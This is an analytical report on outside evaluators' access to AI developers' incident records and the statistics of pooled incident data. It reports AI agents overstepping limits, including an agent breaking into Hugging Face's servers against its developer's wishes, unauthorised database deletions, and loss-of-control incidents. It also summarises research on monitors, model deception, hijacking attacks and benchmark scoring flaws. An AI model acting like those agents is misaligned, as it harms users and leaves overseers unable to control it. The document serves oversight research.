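METR did not need the companies' approval to release the public report, although some earlier contracts had required approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR controlled the report's argument, but it could use the companies' non-public information only where they had already approved it.

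Removing confidential material from an evaluator's report can deprive researchers of useful evidence even when the report's conclusions stay the same. METR's (2025) summary of its advice on tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss models originally compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had followed up one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers could no longer see what OpenAI had changed between the draft and the published paper.

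METR says that participants in the 2026 exercise could also "exit silently" at any point before they approved the release of any of their non-public information. METR names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether any others started and left, which a company with worrying results would have had the most reason to do.

Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It says the companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" without any note in the text. If METR judged well, readers who care only about its conclusion lost little, but a researcher with a different question, such as how often staff approve an agent's actions without reading them, cannot tell whether the missing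 details would have helped.

METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, including which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which protects them much as aggregation-only terms would.

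URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online summary of METR's report, states that METR analysed 44 documented misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acted against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The figure is somewhat uncertain because METR's executive summary does not include it. Some of the 44 incidents may already have been public, since METR drew on published literature as well as the companies' information. The count also has no denominator, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate.

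METR has also checked Anthropic's risk reports. For a review in October 2025, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft of an Anthropic team's internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a later report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so that readers can tell which claims they could check and which they have to take on trust. Readers can't do this with a pooled figure.

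### Investigating an incident afterwards

On 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, METR published the proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It covers the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer, the access investigators might need, and how they should share their findings. A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. An ordinary security investigation can end once investigators know how an intruder got in and what was taken, but those investigating propensities must also determine why the agent acted against its developer's wishes and whether it would do so again.

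Investigators need more than the logs of an incident to explain why it happened. A transcript may show an agent breaking into a server without showing which part of its training encouraged this. To find out, investigators would want to repeat the situation with one thing changed, such as the wording of the task, or with a version of the model from earlier in its training. METR asked for roughly this kind of access in October, in a proposal for assessing unreleased models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits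 on access.

By then METR had tried an investigation with much less access. Two of its staff examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

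The team noticed that transcripts were missing, which an intermediary that received only a total from each company could not have done. This is good evidence for letting people read the files. But the team noticed the gaps because it knew roughly what the records of that attack should contain. Investigators could also compare the transcripts with Hugging Face's own logs of the intrusion, but neither check would work for an event that only OpenAI had seen.

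The team had more material than three people could read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A second team could look for such errors by rereading a sample of the transcripts, but like the first team, it would need OpenAI's permission.

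METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, after OpenAI had redacted non-public information from it. They said they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. According to Reuters, they also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions took into account the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry is reasonable for an organisation that hopes to investigate the next incident, but it means the need for future access partly shaped the report.

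The inquiry covered one event. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. At six days each, a team of three would need well over a year of working days to investigate the other 79. An investigation of this depth suits a few serious cases, and someone would have to choose them by a rule that does not depend on which incidents the developer is willing to discuss.

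### Anthropic's three tiers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company, and the terms followed on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and roughly the same access to internal tools, documents and staff as the company's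 own risk assessors.

Six METR staff have third-tier access, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld material. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

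This should help METR find things it did not know to ask about. Six people who can search internal systems and talk to staff over lunch are less likely to miss a useful dataset, which happened to one of the teams working with Meta in the 2020 election studies. They also depend less on what the company chooses to hand over, and the levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in this respect.

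METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The first two exclusions matter a great deal for research on AI incidents. If a customer's agent deleted a database, the commands and the user's instructions are probably customer data. If Anthropic's lawyers then commissioned an analysis of the cause, it may well be privileged. METR can therefore study Anthropic's own use of agents much more freely than customers' use of them.

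Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Banks cannot choose or remove their inspectors, but Anthropic invited METR, and no law requires it to let METR stay. A developer can also refuse an evaluator. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

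### OpenAI's pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September, using the phrase "employee-like access". OpenAI then published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of these principles would give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding about conduct, such as staff ignoring a monitor's warnings, because publishing it would not help an attacker.

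OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own terms.

METR's part is the most promising for incident research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. METR can take samples of the model's attempts, saved versions of the model, and the records of OpenAI's monitoring system. It can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, so it might find events that no one at OpenAI recorded as incidents. Because it would sample from all the attempts, including uneventful ones, it could also estimate how often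 a failure occurs, at least during training. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can also request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

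Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo would need to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. The rule prevents mistaken remarks from being published as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that might exist only in employees' memories. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

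OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These restrictions may matter more if staff don't feel free to ask for approval. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who have read about them may be more careful about what they tell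 Apollo.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce describes its plan to spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its staff will see a handful of models, selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Outsiders have rarely had access to evaluation records this full. Transluce can ask for more, and it will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an unredacted version of its findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

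Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is the weakest of the four arrangements for informing outsiders.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Conditions on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and unpublished information from four companies | METR controls the report; companies approve the use of their non-public facts |
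| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Transcripts, over six days at OpenAI | OpenAI redacts non-public information |
| Anthropic, first tier | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval; evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Similar to the second tier |
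| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records; approved staff | Redactions; staff statements need attestation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Several AI safety researchers said that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and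 models.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. A lack of standards may explain why the four sets of terms differ, but Anthropic had announced much broader access for METR a month earlier, also without standards. It is too early to say whether the narrower access will produce worse findings, because Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027 and Apollo's four months cannot end before March.

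### Who decides what gets published

The companies supported more editorial independence in public than they did in negotiations. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One source said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October, and the company announced its tiers a week later.

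Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

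Their main reason is to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who has read one developer's training methods could reveal them to a rival, even without meaning to. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both precautions make research harder. Employees may say less in front of a minder, and the company would learn which questions the evaluators were pursuing. A ban on evaluators working at two companies would make it harder to pool the companies' records. METR could send separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither team could easily notice where the two companies' definitions of an incident differed. Limiting the ban to a cooling-off period would at least let evaluators use what they learned about one company's definitions when they later worked at another.

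Some information that developers keep confidential is also evidence of risk. The design of a monitoring system, for example, may be valuable to competitors, but readers may need to know about it to judge whether the monitor would catch a dangerous agent. Anthropic's rule that METR can publicly dispute a redaction is useful in such cases because it lets readers learn about the disagreement, though they still can't resolve it. A third party with permission to read the disputed passage could, much as the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner does with the FCA's confidential files. Transluce has something close to this, because it can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though that committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

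A separate problem is that a developer can be the one paying its evaluator. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic justified paying directly by citing the urgency of the work, and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

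On 18 September, the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what makes an evaluator independent. The number of signatories later passed 200. The researchers wrote that evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, should have no other significant commercial business with them, and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

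Faculty's appointment does not obviously break the rule on payment, since nobody has suggested that its fee depends on its conclusions. The rule on other business is a bigger concern. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's Claude models, so a damaging report by Faculty could hurt Accenture's own sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Accenture could make Faculty's reports easier to trust by publishing its other income from Anthropic and keeping Faculty's managers out of that business.

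METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report suggests that evaluators can come to depend on AI companies for access even when they take no money from them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves trade-offs.

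A law could reduce that dependence by giving evaluators a right of entry, but the White House accord that the leading companies signed in September contains only a voluntary commitment to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Until evaluators have that right, the most useful safeguard is probably for them to publish their terms in a common form. Transluce plans to do this using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' operating conditions. Readers could then tell whether a report omits a subject because the evaluators found nothing or because they could not examine it.

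### What other researchers can reuse

None of these arrangements has a published procedure for other researchers to apply to work with the records, and the evaluators mostly do not have copies to share. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's laptops. OpenAI supplies the devices and workspace for Transluce, and the transcripts stay with OpenAI when the pilot ends.

There are good security reasons for this. METR keeps some confidential material and says it has its security tested or audited at least once a year (METR, 2026). It still had two notable incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An archive of several developers' incident files would probably attract more such attempts.

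Others can reuse only the published work. Because Transluce tests only released models, anyone who can use those models can try to reproduce its results, although usually without the raw chains of thought. Reproduction matters because test results often do not carry over to new conditions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the settings in which evaluators tested the model. A researcher therefore needs those settings, and preferably the failed runs, to know where a published score applies.

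Evaluators could also answer other researchers' questions without releasing any files. For the study of accidental deletions, METR's team at Anthropic might count how many of the company's internal agent sessions ended in an unauthorised deletion, with and without a confirmation step. The count would contain no customer data, legal advice or model architecture. However, it would describe a single named company, so Anthropic would have to accept the publicity. The team's six members would also have to find time for the work alongside their own assessments.

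## Which research questions such arrangements can answer

If METR's team at Anthropic did count unauthorised deletions for other researchers, those researchers would have to decide how far to trust the number. The same is true of any pooled figure from an intermediary. The case for relying on such figures comes down to four premises:

1. The records are comparable, so an event counts the same way whoever recorded it.
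2. The record holders supply all the relevant records.
3. Pooling keeps the information that the question needs.
4. Outsiders can check the result.

If all four are true, researchers can rely on the answer without seeing the records. Whether they are true depends on the question. Pooled records may be good enough to calculate a total but not to explain it, and a company that reports every serious incident may leave out most of the minor ones.

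### A test on insurance claims

Waymo runs driverless robotaxis. People who think a Waymo car injured them or damaged their property can claim compensation, but outsiders cannot see the claim files. Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, has data on claims against human drivers. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) combines the two sets of records for San Francisco and Phoenix.

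They chose insurance claims because crash reports are hard to compare. Waymo explains on its safety data page that operators of automated vehicles must report any contact that causes even slight damage. In 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. But human drivers don't tell the police about an estimated 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage (elsewhere the same page puts the property-damage figure at 69.7%). Claims are a more consistent measure because someone has to ask for money and an adjuster decides who was responsible.

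Di Lillo and colleagues built the human baseline from claims made between 2016 and 2021 for cars registered in the zip codes where Waymo operated. Insurers measure exposure in years of cover, so the team converted it to miles using each state's average annual mileage per vehicle. They then weighted the two cities' rates by the share of Waymo's miles driven in each. Those shares differed between cars with and without a safety driver, so they calculated a separate baseline for each group.

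The match was still imperfect because the human drivers also used freeways, which Waymo largely avoided at the time. The team could not remove freeway claims because the data did not include crash locations. They expected the effect to be negligible, but nobody can test that without Swiss Re's data.

Over 3.9 million driverless miles, Waymo had no bodily injury claims; at the human rate, it would have had about four. It had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. The 0.78 figure is based on only three claims, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 2.27. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports the results of a follow-up covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 expected from human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the expected 26.

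Three of the first study's six authors worked for Swiss Re and three for Waymo. Five of the six also wrote the follow-up, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, with one new co-author. Swiss Re was therefore a partner with useful records of its own, not a neutral intermediary that an outside researcher could approach with a question.

Outsiders could check the method and arithmetic but not the underlying insurance claims. Waymo says the paper describes both bodily injury claims, so a reader could look for them in NHTSA's public crash reports. A missing property damage claim would be much harder to notice.

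The best check came from other data, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Both studies show a large reduction, and the 68% and 88% figures may not contradict each other, because the institute counted crashes that Waymo's cars were involved in, while the claims cover only those for which Waymo was liable or likely to be.

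Waymo also publishes its miles driven and a list of the NHTSA reports behind each of its crash figures, so anyone can recount the crashes. But Waymo has a good record, and a company with a worse one has less reason to publish the same data. The institute wants NHTSA to require every operator to disclose its miles.

### How many incidents there were

Some incidents are never recorded. An intermediary with records from two sources can estimate how many are missing from both by checking how many incidents appear in both, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

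Suppose that a developer's log contains 60 accidental deletions and customers' complaints contain 40, with 20 in both. Together they contain 80 separate deletions. The log includes half of the deletions that customers complained about. If it also includes half of all the others, the total is

60 × 40 / 20 = 120

and 40 deletions are in neither source.

This works only if the sources are independent, meaning that a deletion in one is no more likely than any other to be in the other. Severe incidents tend to break this assumption, because both the developer and the customer notice them. Here are the same 60, 40 and 20 divided by severity:

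| | Developer's log | Complaints | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30 | 30 | 18 | 50 |
| Minor | 30 | 10 | 2 | 150 |
| All, without the split | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |

Estimating the two groups separately gives 200 deletions instead of 120. Most of the missing ones are minor, and their number is very uncertain because the estimate depends on only two matches. With one match, the estimate for minor deletions would be 300, and with three it would be 100.

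The estimate is instead too high if customers complain mainly about deletions that the developer has missed, because the overlap is then too small.

Only someone who can match individual records can do any of this. A researcher who has only the totals of 60 and 40 knows that the two sources contain between 60 and 100 separate deletions. Matching also takes judgement, since a customer may write "my files vanished on Tuesday" about an event that the log shows as a command and a time. To find duplicates in their public registry, Kumar and colleagues linked candidates by identifiers, shared quotations, company and date, and similar titles, and a curator reviewed every link.

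But they warn that the overlap can't reveal how many events nobody disclosed, because their sources draw on one another and are not random samples. A developer's log and its customers' complaints should be closer to independent than two news reports of the same event. This would not hold if the developer logged deletions only after customers complained.

### Rates and trends

A pooled incident rate can rise even while agents become safer at both the tasks developers class as low-risk, such as summarising documents, and those they class as high-risk, such as changing a database.

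| | Low-risk runs | Failures | High-risk runs | Failures | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 1.9% |
| Second year | 500 | 4 (0.8%) | 500 | 40 (8%) | 4.4% |

Both kinds of task became a fifth less likely to fail, but the overall failure rate more than doubled because customers, perhaps encouraged by the improvement, gave the agents five times as much high-risk work.

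An intermediary can correct for this by applying the second year's rates to the first year's mix of tasks. That gives 7.2 failures in low-risk runs and 8 in high-risk runs, or 1.5% overall, down from 1.9%. To do this, it needs the task type of every run, including those without failures.

Waymo's crash rates vary at least as much from city to city. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes in NHTSA's public files from June 2025 to April 2026. The rate per million miles was 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin, and 5.6 overall. The overall rate would have been 6.8 if Waymo had driven the same distance in each city.

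Jang had to estimate the miles in each city, and the estimate for Austin looks too low. Jang divided the period's miles by each city's share of all Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025. Austin's share was 6.3%, or about 10.8 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo reported 21.1 million miles for Austin, nearly double the total six months earlier, while Phoenix's total had grown by about a third. Austin's real crash rate was therefore probably below 10.2, and Phoenix's above 2.9. Anyone can find this kind of error when the company publishes its exposure figures, but only the intermediary could find it if the figures were confidential.

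Trends also depend on which developers take part. Suppose five developers with equal numbers of runs have 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 incidents per 1,000 runs, an average of 3. If the developer with the highest rate leaves, the average falls to 1.5, although no agent has become safer.

Comparing the same four developers in both years would correct the error, but it could reveal the rate of the developer that left. If the intermediary publishes last year's average for the four, anyone can calculate that rate: 5 × 3 − 4 × 1.5 = 9. Reporting "no change" for the four discloses just as much, because readers then know that their average last year was also 1.5. The intermediary could safely say little more than that the fall came mainly from a change in membership. This would keep researchers from drawing a false conclusion but would not give them a usable trend.

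### Causes and individual developers

Pooled figures can make a useful safeguard look harmful. Suppose the two rows in the table of low-risk and high-risk runs describe two groups of products in the same year, and only the products in the second row ask for confirmation before acting. Confirmation cuts failures by a fifth in both low-risk and high-risk tasks. But developers have added it mainly to products that do risky work, so products with confirmation fail in 4.4% of runs and the others in 1.9%. A researcher who saw only these two totals would conclude that confirmation more than doubles the risk of failure.

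Splitting the figures by type of task solves this problem. It would not help if the products also differed in something nobody recorded, such as how experienced their users were. Reading whole files, as the anaesthetists did in the Closed Claims Project, can suggest what went wrong in each case, but it does not show how often the same circumstances ended without harm.

More data can only help so much when there are few companies to compare. Jang studied whether crash rates in one city help predict those in similar cities, using simulated data built to have this pattern. With four cities, a single test could not reliably detect the pattern, however many crashes there were. Detecting it 80% of the time, against a simpler measure of similarity, took about twelve cities. A study of why some AI developers have fewer incidents than others would have the same problem, because millions more runs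 from the same five developers would still leave only five companies to compare.

Under aggregation-only terms, researchers cannot ask which developer has the highest rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used public records to compare driverless cars in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 in its later commercial service. Pooling all three gives about 34, more than twice Waymo's rate and little more than half of either of Cruise's rates. The pooled rate would have been of almost no use to a city deciding which company to allow on its streets.

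Kumar and colleagues reject using their registry to rank companies, partly because companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in it. Confidential records could have the same bias, even if they named the developers. To rank developers fairly, an intermediary would have to compare how they log failures before comparing their failure rates.

### Whether an evaluation predicts failures in use

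Evaluation scores are harder to pool than incidents because developers measure their agents in different ways. Suppose developer A gives an attacker one try at each task, and the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. Developer B's agent is equally secure, but B allows ten tries. If each try is independent, at least one succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The average of the two scores, 37.5%, is not the success rate under either test, and it would make A's agent look less secure and B's more secure than their own scores do.

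Measured success rates can vary widely with the attack used and the number of attempts. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported on attempts to hijack an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and a new one written for the test worked 81% of the time. Separately, repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have risen close to 100%, so some tasks evidently resisted attack much better than others. An intermediary therefore needs the results of individual attempts, because it can't calculate a 25-attempt score from a one-attempt score.

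Scoring rules also affect results. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service test, because in some tasks the right outcome was to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues point out that AgentDojo, the public test the institute had adapted, checks what has changed in the simulated environment. A test that looks only at the agent's text could count a failure when the agent agreed to delete a file but never deleted it.

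The choice of tools determines which failures a test can find. Kumar and colleagues sorted the cases in InjecAgent, which contains only attacks, by the kind of product they resemble: 434 are like enterprise assistants, 434 like browser agents and 186 like coding agents. None fits the other nine categories in their registry, which include consumer chatbots and multi-agent systems. To cover failures that happen without an attacker, they suggest varying the workload, permissions and system state, and testing how the agent recovers.

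Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company withheld or softened negative findings. An intermediary with the full evaluation records could group the scores by number of tries, tools and scoring rule before pooling them, but with five developers, many groups would contain only one company. Having one evaluator run the same test on every developer's model would be better. METR's work with four companies on its Frontier Risk Report suggests that developers might agree to this.

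To learn whether scores predict failures in use, the intermediary also has to match each model's score with its later incident rate. Averages across all models cannot show whether models with worse scores have more incidents. Five developers would provide five pairs of scores and incident rates, and a correlation across five pairs has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Treating each model version and type of task separately would give more pairs, although versions from one developer are likely to resemble one another. The intermediary could do the matching privately and publish only the correlation.

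A weak correlation between test scores and incidents would not prove the test was useless. If a developer responds to a bad score by adding safeguards or delaying release, the model may have few incidents because the test worked. The intermediary would therefore need to know what changed between the test and the release.

Even with good records, a rate measured in one setting is hard to apply to another. Jang used the Waymo data to forecast crashes in Boston, where the model had no local data. The central estimate was 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 8.3. San Francisco, which the model treated as the most similar city, had a rate of 7.0. An insurer should be cautious about relying on an estimate so far below that rate.

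### What the remedies cost

Researchers could register their query with the intermediary before anyone runs it. For the deletion study, they would define an accidental deletion, list the types of task, and say how to treat sessions with no record of the agent's permissions. The intermediary would publish the answer whatever it was. This would stop anyone from choosing the most convenient result afterwards, which is a danger when the result depends on which incidents the analyst counts, as it did in the FCA's study of technology changes. The researchers would lose some freedom to follow up surprises, and would have to label any later analysis as exploratory. Developers would also see the question in advance and could object to it or withdraw.

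Cases are easier to compare if the intermediary's own staff classify each one, but the work is slow. If two people each spend half an hour on each of 2,000 files, the total is 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. They should also work separately. The second reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' registry could see the first one's labels, so the team could not report how often two people would agree. The uneventful runs need less effort because the intermediary can classify a random sample. With 1,000 runs, it could estimate the share of high-risk work to within about three percentage points, enough to correct for a change as large as the one from 10% to 50%.

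If the intermediary published a list of participants with the dates on which they joined and left, readers would know when a developer had withdrawn. But they would also know whose rate they could find by subtraction. In the example of the five developers, they would learn which developer the 9 belonged to. The intermediary could reduce departures by asking developers to commit for two or three years, though some would then refuse to join. Developers should also report how many runs they left out, since a developer that stays in the scheme can still withhold its worst product.

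In an independent re-analysis, a second team uses the same records to answer the same question. It could catch errors in the code, doubtful categories and mistaken matches, but each developer would have to approve more people, and the intermediary would have to pay for and supervise them. Rerunning the original code would cost less but would repeat any mistake in the definitions. Neither method would find a deletion that a developer had left out of the records, unless the second team also had another source, such as customers' complaints.
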